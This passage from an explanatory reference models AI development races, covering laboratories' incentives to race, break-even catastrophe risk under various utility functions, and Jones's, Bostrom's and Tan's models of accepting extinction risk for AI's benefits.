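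Both using models and training them contribute to the hazard. State hazard comes from the models already in use. It depends on how capable they are and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training stronger models with unknown properties, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. If *F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

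[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* measures state hazard and *k* measures step hazard. In the baseline, each source contributes half of the danger at full speed. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a laboratory at full speed crosses in the last three months.

Each year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 to safety knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. A laboratory that slows its capability research therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more safety knowledge but also spends longer there. In the baseline, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so going slower reduces the risk.

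### When is another month of delay worth it?

Each laboratory that survives the takeoff period has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B* for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any laboratory reduces these payoffs to zero for everyone. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 8 percent, so a laboratory that arrives a year before both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

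If one of three evenly matched laboratories arrived a month later, its expected payoff would fall by 2.75 percent. The delay itself would reduce the payoff by 0.25 percent, because money that arrives later is worth less. It would also lower the laboratory's chance of winning 3*B* by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B*. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory expects 2*B* (*B* from its own business plus a one-third chance of 3*B*), so the lower chance of winning would reduce its payoff by another 2.5 percent.

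The benefit is a better chance of survival. Gan calls the hazard that a month of delay removes, if all three laboratories delay, the value of a month, *V*. A laboratory that delays alone removes only a third of *V*, because the other two carry on as before. It accepts the delay if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 percent, which he rounds to 8.3. For *N* laboratories, the condition is

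*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075 per month) and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories could win (one half).

If arriving early didn't help to win the prize, a laboratory that delayed by another month would lose only the 0.25 percent from discounting. It would then accept the delay whenever *V*/3 was at least 0.25 percent, so the threshold for *V* would be 0.75 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same speed for everyone, all three laboratories delay together and remove the whole of *V*, and their chances of winning stay the same, so the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. When *V* is between 0.25 and 0.75 percent, a racing laboratory therefore refuses a delay that would make all three better off.

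When one of the three laboratories speeds up, the added danger threatens all three equally, but that laboratory counts only the third that threatens its own payoff. Gan calls the other two thirds the hazard externality. If each laboratory had to count all the risk its research adds but still competed for the prize, it would accept a month of delay when *V* was at least 2.75 percent.

In the baseline, *V* falls as laboratories slow down, because a slower industry has already learned more, so another month removes less danger. In each situation, laboratories settle at the speed where *V* equals the threshold. The 37 months in the table come from applying Gan's formula for the arrival date, and the other results are his own.

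| Situation | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the risk its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

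In this model, racing instead of following the best common rule adds 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. But that rule requires laboratories to almost stop improving their models, and takeoff ends within six years only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it exceeds everything the laboratories had at the start. Investors might not fund that growth under such a rule.

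A shorter delay achieves much less. If the common rule can postpone the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. Racing then adds 28 percentage points, close to the 35 in the AI Futures Project's example. That example supplied the model's main inputs, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Why the contest explains 91 or 39 percent of the gap

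The contest's share of the risk depends on which of two changes comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. Making laboratories count all the risk their own research adds would then lower it to 6 percent. If laboratories count that risk first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the total reduction.

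The order in which Gan removes the two causes matters because their effects multiply. The contest adds 2.5 percent to what a laboratory loses by delaying a month. A laboratory that counts all the risk its own research adds needs an extra 2.5 percent of hazard reduction to make up for this, but one that counts only a third of that risk needs an extra 7.5 percent. Removing either cause also removes this combined effect, so whichever cause Gan removes first appears more important. He also reports the average over the two orders, which attributes 65 percent to the contest. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide the effect between the causes, but no fact about the laboratories makes 65 percent the true share.

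The separate results are more useful for policy than the division. Either change alone would slow the laboratories greatly. Without the contest, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain a race at the assumed speed, even together, because they justify refusing a month of delay only when it would remove less than 0.75 percent.

Changing the number of laboratories affects both causes. With two, each takes into account half the danger it adds and has only one rival, so the threshold falls to 5 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 53 percent. With four, the threshold rises to 10.6 percent, and the laboratories put all the computing power they can into capability research, which raises the probability to 81 percent. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. When Gan instead assigns each laboratory a fixed danger,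 adding laboratories can make each one slower, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

### If the race is less dangerous

Many researchers would reject 75 percent as far too high, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent. He takes this figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. He considers it a cautious choice because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. He adjusts the productivity of safety research and the strength of the contest so that laboratories again put half their computing power into capability research.

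| Result | Race with 75% risk | Race with 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Risk that racing adds | 69 points | 21 points |
| Hazard a month of delay must remove in the race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each counts all its own added risk | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the added risk that disappears with the contest, if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
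| The same, if the hazard externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

Racing still accounts for most of the danger, but on average the contest no longer accounts for most of the added risk. When delay removes less hazard, less competitive pressure is enough to make a laboratory refuse to delay. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of the 1.7 percent threshold, and the contest accounts for only about 1.

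The model breaks down at the survey medians of 5 and 10 percent, because below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories beyond the speed that Gan assumes, leaving no effect of the contest to measure. With a 5 percent risk at full speed, a month of delay removes only 0.31 percent of hazard, barely above the 0.25 percent that a common rule requires. Even if everyone accepts the rest of the model, the case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on whether the risk is closer to the survey medians or to the AI Futures Project's example.

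### One laboratory, open publication and audits

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. A smaller cut achieves a similar share. If the laboratory cuts its research to 5 percent, the probability falls to 65 percent, while a common limit of 5 percent would lower it to 40 percent.

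The rivals slow down because one competitor has almost dropped out. Each now has nearly even odds of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, about 2.5*B* instead of 2*B*. The value of a month's head start also rises, but by less, so they accept delay at a slightly lower threshold. A different prize value could make them speed up instead.

This improvement leaves the laboratory that holds back worse off. By Gan's formulas, its expected payoff falls from about 0.48*B* in the race to 0.38*B*, whereas a rule that bound all three laboratories would give each about 1.6*B*. A voluntary pledge to follow the common speed would fail because each laboratory could gain by breaking it.

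Open publication could replace the common rule under ideal conditions. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because extra research by one of three laboratories would bring forward everyone's arrival by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would raise the shared danger by the same fraction. Each laboratory would therefore face the same ratio of danger to speed as under the common rule, and would choose the same pace.

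This openness differs from the kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams can see how far ahead a rival is but can't use its findings to catch up. Real publication would fall short of the ideal because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement but considers it less desirable for the United States to publish its research alone.

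The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race, because another month of head start is worth just as much as before. Audits could still make the laboratories safer. If they brought every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, a slightly larger reduction than one laboratory could achieve through near-total restraint. The laboratories would use part of the safety gain to go faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent.

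### When slower development adds risk

Delay helps in these calculations because safety knowledge lowers the hazard faster than exposure to dangerous systems raises it. At the speed of the race, another month of delay removes 10.8 percent of the hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 percent through longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, every month of delay would make catastrophe more likely. Laboratories would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

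A slower takeoff can increase the total risk even if people learn to make AI safer along the way. Suppose that AI is equally dangerous at every level of capability and that all the danger comes from having it in use. Safety knowledge would still reduce the hazard each month, but a slower takeoff would have the same early months as a fast one plus extra months at the end, each adding a little risk. Delay helps when the most dangerous stage lies ahead and people can use the time to prepare for it.

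The value of delay also depends on the length of the takeoff period. If the same 75 percent risk falls within nine months instead of 18, the risk from another month of exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the gain from safety knowledge stays at about 11 percent.

Some critics of slowdowns worry that chips would accumulate while laboratories hold back, and that laboratories could use all of them at once if the restraint ended. The AI Futures Project, which has proposed a plan for international restraint, also warns that the collapse of an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a 2026 critique of that plan, questions whether a faster takeoff would be much more dangerous. Its author expects the risk to depend on how much people know about alignment when takeoff begins, and a delay would give them time to learn more.

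Gan's model assumes that the critique is right on this point. Its step hazard depends on how much capability increases, not on how quickly, so a sudden leap is dangerous only because it leaves less time for learning. If rapid change also makes mistakes harder to notice and correct, the model underestimates the danger of a pause that ends abruptly.

According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed limit on research slows development most at low levels of capability, but extra time is more valuable later, when systems are more dangerous and can help with safety research. Every laboratory in Gan's model chooses a fixed research share, so a rule that became stricter as capability rose might achieve more than his results suggest.

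Competitors that the rule does not cover limit how long the delay can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, which learns from their models. But a domestic rule that stretched takeoff from 18 to 69 months would last several times longer than the American lead, and Gan does not model a foreign rival. His estimate of a 47 percent probability of catastrophe when the delay is limited to one year is therefore a better guide to what the United States could achieve alone.

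### The inputs behind the numbers

The benefit of delay depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan's estimate of that productivity has a weak basis. He sets it so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He takes the 40 percent from an AI Futures Project example about a ceiling on companies' risk, not a pause. If safety research were three quarters as productive, the same pause would lower the risk only from 86 to 60 percent, and the laboratories would race as fast as they could, with an 89 percent probability of catastrophe.

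The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan assumes that laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to produce that result. His model can therefore show what such a race would require, but it isn't evidence that laboratories behave this way. If a head start were half as valuable, laboratories in the model would use 8 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75.

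In his model, Gan keeps each laboratory's safety research at 5 percent unless he changes it for all of them. He has to fix it because customers bring in no money during takeoff, so a laboratory that could choose freely would move its customers' computing power into safety. Real companies that depend on revenue can't do that so easily.

The laboratories in Gan's model also care only about their own money, and they value each additional dollar equally. A laboratory ends up with 4*B* if it wins safely, *B* if another laboratory does, and nothing if there is a catastrophe. This corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. Catastrophe is therefore no worse for a laboratory than bankruptcy, even if it kills the people who run it. If the laboratories also counted those deaths, or cared more about keeping *B* than about gaining another 3*B*, they would accept a month of delay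 for a smaller reduction in hazard, and the race would be slower than Gan's figures suggest.

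## How does a shared catastrophe change the expected utility of racing?

How much risk a competitor would accept to race depends on what it would get without racing and on how bad it considers catastrophe. Suppose for now that one side can either race or accept an agreed share, that its rival would honour the agreement, and that the probability of catastrophe in a race is given. How the rival would react is a separate problem.

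### The break-even risk

Let *A* be the side's expected utility from a race that ends safely, averaged over winning and losing. Let *S* be the utility of the agreed share and *K* the utility of catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is *d* in the race and *d*₀ under the agreement.

The race then has an expected utility of (1 − *d*)*A* + *dK*, and the agreement has (1 − *d*₀)*S* + *d*₀*K*. Subtracting *K* from both shows that the race is better when

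(1 − *d*)(*A* − *K*) > (1 − *d*₀)(*S* − *K*).

As long as a safe race is better than catastrophe, *A* − *K* is positive, so dividing by it gives

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *d*₀) > (*S* − *K*)/(*A* − *K*).

The left side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the race divided by the chance under the agreement. The right side is the value of the share divided by the value of a safe race, with both values measured relative to catastrophe. If the share provides 90 percent of the value of a safe race, racing has higher expected utility only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is more than 90 percent of what it would be under the agreement.

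When the agreement carries no risk, the condition becomes

*d* < (*A* − *S*)/(*A* − *K*).

The numerator is how much more a safe race is worth than the agreed share, and the denominator is how much more it is worth than a catastrophe. A worse catastrophe increases the denominator, which lowers the acceptable risk. If *A* is no higher than *S*, the side has no reason to race even if a catastrophe is impossible.

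### A worked example

This example uses numbers invented for this reference, which do not describe any real competitor. Each side has 1 unit of resources today. An agreement to share equally would give each side 100 units, while a race that ends safely would give the winner 190 and the loser 10. The total is 200 either way, so a safe race changes only how the resources are divided, and even the loser would have ten times as much as today. Both sides consider catastrophe as bad as being left with 0.01 units, and the agreement carries no risk of catastrophe.

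The table gives the highest risk of catastrophe that a side would accept in order to race. The last column gives the lowest chance of winning at which it would enter a race with no risk of catastrophe.

| Relative risk aversion | Certain to win | 90% odds of winning | Odds needed for a riskless race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6.5% | 3.6% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.005% | Refuses any race | 95% |

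With linear utility, an actor certain to win the race would gain 90 units over the share and lose 190 in a catastrophe, so it would accept a risk of up to 90/190, or 47 percent. With logarithmic utility, the win is worth 5.25, the share 4.61 and catastrophe −4.61. Winning therefore adds only 0.64 to the share, while a catastrophe would take away 9.85, so the actor would accept a risk of only up to 0.64/9.85, or 6.5 percent.

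Concave utility reduces the acceptable risk in two ways. It shrinks the prize, because the units between 100 and 190 come on top of a hundredfold gain. It also magnifies the loss, because catastrophe would take away the first units as well as the last. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the extra 90 units are worth less than 0.005 on a scale where the loss from catastrophe is 100. People probably fall between the last two rows. The essay *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5, at which a racer certain of winning would accept a risk of about 0.3 percent.

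The same two effects reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' measure of how much a side minds losing. In this example, enmity is 0.95 with linear utility, 0.30 with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 with a relative risk aversion of 2.

### The cost of losing and the cost of catastrophe

A side that refuses to race may be afraid of catastrophe, or it may simply be afraid of coming second. The formula can separate these motives. If the agreement is riskless, the race is better or worse than the share by

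(*A* − *S*) − *d*(*A* − *K*).

The first term, *A* − *S*, is the value of the gamble on winning, which would be the same if catastrophe were impossible. The second term is the loss from catastrophe. The table shows both for logarithmic utility and a 10 percent risk. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that would be as good as the race.

| Odds of winning | Gamble on winning | Catastrophe | Total | Sure amount as good as the race |
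|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.83 | −0.84 | −1.67 | 19 units |
| 90% | +0.35 | −0.96 | −0.61 | 54 units |
| 100% | +0.64 | −0.99 | −0.34 | 71 units |

At even odds, the two losses are almost equal. Without any risk of catastrophe, the race would be about as good as a guaranteed 44 units, so this side would already prefer the share of 100. The risk of catastrophe makes the race much worse but doesn't change the decision.

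With a 90 percent chance of winning, this side would race if not for the shared loss. A catastrophe is slightly worse for a likely winner than for a side with even odds, because the likely winner has more to lose. But moving from even odds to 90 percent raises the value of the gamble by 1.18 and the loss from catastrophe by only 0.12. Strong competitors are therefore more willing to race than weak ones.

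The relative harm from the gamble and from catastrophe is different for other utility functions. With linear utility and even odds, the gamble doesn't change expected utility, because the average of 190 and 10 is 100, so the shared loss is the only reason to refuse. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and the same odds, the gamble lowers expected utility by 0.04 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe lowers it by 10. Either would be enough reason for this side to refuse, but nearly all of the harm it expects from the race comes from catastrophe.

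### Putting a value on catastrophe

The value of 0.01 units for catastrophe is arbitrary, but economists have one way to base such a number on evidence. They look at how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and infer how much they value a year of life.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses this method to model a society that must weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. He notes that a typical American estimate values a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. He sets the utility of death at zero and adjusts the utility function until a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. By his formulas, death is then as bad as living on about one four-hundredth of today's consumption if utility is logarithmic, and on one seventh if relative risk aversion is 2.

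The next table applies several values of catastrophe, including this one, to a side that is certain to win.

| Catastrophe is as bad as | Linear | Logarithmic | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 47% | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 units | 47% | 6.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 units | 47% | 4.4% | 0.00005% |
| Death, by Jones's method | 46% | 5.7% | 0.07% |

With linear utility, the value of catastrophe hardly matters, because 0.1 and 0.0001 units are both negligible next to a prize of 190. Making catastrophe a thousand times worse halves the acceptable risk with logarithmic utility, but divides it by a thousand with a relative risk aversion of 2. The 0.005 percent figure is therefore no more reliable than the guessed value of catastrophe behind it. Jones's method raises the figure to 0.07 percent, which is still far below any worrying estimate of the risk from a race.

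Even this method probably understates how bad a catastrophe would be. It measures what people would pay to avoid their own deaths, but a catastrophe would also kill their families and end whatever they hoped to leave behind. Jones notes that many people consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although each person's chance of dying is the same and his model treats the two as equally bad.

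Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, even without this concern, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American economic output per person.

### When restraint is risky too

An agreement would probably not remove all the danger. Someone might break it in secret, or the AI that eventually arrives under it might still escape control. If the agreement carries a risk of its own, the general condition can be rearranged to give the highest acceptable risk in the race:

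*d*₀ + (1 − *d*₀)(*A* − *S*)/(*A* − *K*).

The added risk a side will accept to race is therefore the risk it would accept if the agreement were riskless, multiplied by the chance that the agreement avoids catastrophe. The following results set *d*₀ at 5 percent and again value catastrophe the same as 0.01 units.

| Relative risk aversion | Certain winner's limit | Of which added by racing | Limit at 90% odds | Of which added by racing |
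|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 45 points | 45% | 40 points |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 11.2% | 6.2 points | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 5.005% | 0.005 points | Just under 5% | None |

When the alternative to racing is risky, a side will accept more total risk but add slightly less, because there is less left to lose. A competitor with logarithmic utility that accepts an 11.2 percent risk in this case is no more reckless than one that accepts 6.5 percent when the alternative is riskless. In the last row, at 90 percent odds, this side would join a race only if it were safer than the agreement.

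In the AI Futures Project's example from the previous section, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent in a race and 40 percent under a safety regime. A competitor certain to win and with linear utility would then accept a risk of at most 68 percent, so even the most reckless competitor in this example would prefer the agreed share. With Roussel and colleagues' estimates of 15 percent for racing and zero for a pause, the same competitor would race, but it would not if its utility were logarithmic.

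Some conclusions hold for every value of catastrophe and of *d*₀ tried here. A side that is certain to win accepts more risk than one that might lose. A side with linear utility accepts several times as much added risk as one with logarithmic utility, which accepts far more than one with a relative risk aversion of 2. The value of the gamble on winning doesn't depend on the value of catastrophe, so a side with logarithmic utility and even odds always prefers the share to a race that is no safer. The exact limits are much less certain, especially for high risk aversion.

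The size and reliability of a side's share under the agreement also matter. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the rival will cheat and win safely, leaving this side with 10 units. This lowers the expected utility of the agreement, so a side with logarithmic utility that is certain to win a race would accept up to an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, instead of 6.5 percent. A 5 percent risk of catastrophe under the agreement would raise that limit by almost the same amount, but when the concern is cheating, the race adds all 11 points of risk.

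### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones's own model, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, has a single decision-maker acting for all of society, so it has no race. The decision-maker chooses how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a risk Jones chose only for illustration.

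The decision-maker should keep using the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. At today's living standards, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1 percent risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. The growth is worth 10 percent of consumption, so the decision-maker should start using the AI. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with additional consumption. Once it is worth ten years of consumption, the loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and the decision-maker should stop.

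How soon this happens depends on how concave utility is.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Suppose utility is logarithmic and using the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly with consumption that people should keep using the AI until they are 55 times richer, even though this means accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones found this result surprising, and it depends heavily on the annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent, the expected loss of life is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption from the start, which is more than the growth is worth, so the best choice is never to use the AI.

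Jones also considers a one-time decision. Society can either adopt AI and face the whole risk of extinction immediately, or do without AI forever and grow by 2 percent a year. The next table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
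| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds little utility for a cautious society. When relative risk aversion is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Life today therefore has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A society that risks losing 6 to gain at most 1 should not accept a large chance of losing. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, and Jones finds that under it society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He considers this result unappealing, and it is one reason to doubt logarithmic utility as a guide to gambles of this size.

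In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024), Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, the racing companies' behavior might be closer to the first row of the table, while the people who share the catastrophe belong in lower rows.

### When AI also lengthens life

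In the last column of that table, AI halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Even a society with a relative risk aversion of 3 should then accept a more than one-in-four risk of catastrophe. Additional wealth loses value as people get richer, but Jones describes additional years of life as being in the same units as the years a catastrophe would take away.

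Part of this effect comes from how Jones counts people. He adds up the welfare of everyone who will live and keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* shows how much the acceptable risk depends on such choices. If AI brings unlimited consumption and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent when welfare is proportional to population, 36 percent when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent with a more cautious function. But growing birth numbers don't fully explain the high figures. In another of Jones's examples, with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

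The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher figures by counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they would live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy as long as

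(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person has nothing to gain. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

The 97 percent limit assumes that the fourteenth century of a life is worth as much as the first. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before, using a relative risk aversion of 0.26 from health research. By the simple rule above, this would lower the limit only to about 93 percent. A preference for sooner benefits lowers it much more. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, a rate Bostrom uses, his assumptions imply a limit of 44 percent.

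Leaving out future generations also raises the limit, because people alive now will die anyway, while humanity might otherwise continue for a very long time. An earlier model of this kind, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom leaves the interests of future people for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

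### Why a world without AI is a misleading alternative to a race

In both Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's simple rule, the alternative to a dangerous AI is having no advanced AI. A competitor deciding whether to race can usually also choose to get AI later, more safely and together with its rival. This option is worth more than the status quo, so the competitor has less to gain from taking the risk. In the break-even formula, this raises *S* and lowers the acceptable *d*.

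The worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the alternative to racing is staying at 1 unit forever instead of receiving 100.

| Relative risk aversion | Certain winner's limit if the alternative is the agreed share | Limit if the alternative is no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 47% | 99% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6.5% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 1% |

With logarithmic utility, going from 1 unit to 190 is worth 5.25, but the agreed share provides 4.61 of that. Most of the gamble's appeal comes from having AI, and winning the race adds little. Even a side that was certain to lose the race, and so would get 10 units if there were no catastrophe, would accept a 33 percent risk of catastrophe if the only alternative were to stay at 1.

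Jones's formulas give the same result for a whole society. In the next table, AI available today brings 10 percent growth and doesn't change mortality. The row for 2 percent growth without AI repeats his cutoffs, and the others come from putting different alternatives into his model. In the last two rows, society grows by 2 percent a year while it waits, then adopts an AI with the same benefits and no risk.

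| Alternative to risky AI today | Nearly logarithmic | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no growth | 44% | 12% | 7% |
| No AI and 2% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Safe AI in ten years | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Safe AI in one year | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If AI also halves mortality and relative risk aversion is 2, the option of waiting ten years for a safe version lowers the acceptable risk from 29 percent to about 6 percent. Under Bostrom's formula for expected years of life, the same option lowers the most risk someone should accept to have superintelligence now even further, from 97 percent to 21 percent. If the wait is only a year, his limit is 2.4 percent, roughly the share of people who would die while waiting.

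Jones mentions that it may be best to postpone AI until people can reduce its risk, but he does not model this. Bostrom models it and finds that the best delay is often short. If the risk begins at 20 percent and safety research halves it every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, which lowers the risk to about 3 percent. If the risk begins at 50 percent and falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19 percent. Slow safety research makes each year of waiting less useful, while people continue to die at the same rate.

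Another extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever AI is switched off. In the case where this growth matters most, it shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. Houlden also examines a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause does more harm than good because it delays the growth from AI. It helps only when utility is mildly concave and either the future counts for a lot or the pause achieves the larger reduction. A more cautious society would use AI for only a few years anyway, so it would benefit little from a slightly lower annual risk.

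The prospect of longer lives is a reason to want AI, but it can also be a reason not to race for it. If everybody would get the cures no matter who built the AI, the cures would add the same amount to the utility of a safe win, a safe loss and the agreed share. *A* − *S* would not change, but *A* − *K* would grow, so the acceptable risk would fall. In the worked example, if longer life added 5 to the utility of every outcome except catastrophe, a side certain to win and with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of 4.3 percent instead of 6.5 percent. A side would have a reason to race for the cures only if it expected its rival to withhold them or if racing would bring them sooner.

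If restraint might last forever, the status quo is a fairer comparison. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban, especially if it stopped development in every country. A competitor that saw a one-in-five chance of this would have to include it when valuing the agreement. With logarithmic utility and a certain win, it would then accept up to a 16 percent risk of catastrophe to race, more than twice as much as if it were sure the pause would end.

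## Why might a larger catastrophe fail to deter racing?

A worse catastrophe makes an agreed share more attractive than a race. But a competitor with no agreement to rely on must choose between deploying its own system first and letting its rival do so. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect that choice, because both sides would suffer it whoever went first. The May 2026 revision of the paper is titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

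Tan wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development even though leading figures in the field warn of disaster. Real options theory, a branch of finance, predicts that great uncertainty would make them wait, because an investor who can invest now or later may learn something in the meantime that prevents an expensive mistake. Even rivals for the same patent may all hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. In those models, however, a failed investment costs only the investor's own money.

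### Leading and following

The model has two states that care only about expected value, so their utility is linear. The first to deploy artificial general intelligence becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let *V* be the value of a system that works as intended, *a* the chance that the system is aligned and so does work as intended, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *f* the follower's share of its value. If the system is misaligned, each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it *C*. The leader's expected payoff is

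(1 − *f*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*C* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*faV* − (1 − *a*)*C*.

Both states lose (1 − *a*)*C*, the expected cost of catastrophe. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which a state doesn't mind which role it has, this term cancels. What remains is (1 − 2*f*)*aV* = *I*, or

*V* = *I* / [*a*(1 − 2*f*)].

He calls this value the preemption threshold. If AI is worth more than the threshold, a state would rather deploy than have its rival deploy, however large *C* is.

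A state that had no rival would ask only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself. The leader's payoff is positive when *V* is greater than

[*I* + (1 − *a*)*C*] / [*a*(1 − *f*)],

which Tan calls the survival threshold. This one does rise with the cost of catastrophe. The table applies both formulas to a deployment that costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of alignment, with nothing for the follower. The last column gives the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two states together.

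| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Deploying beats following | Deploying is worthwhile in itself | Worthwhile for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

### The suicide region

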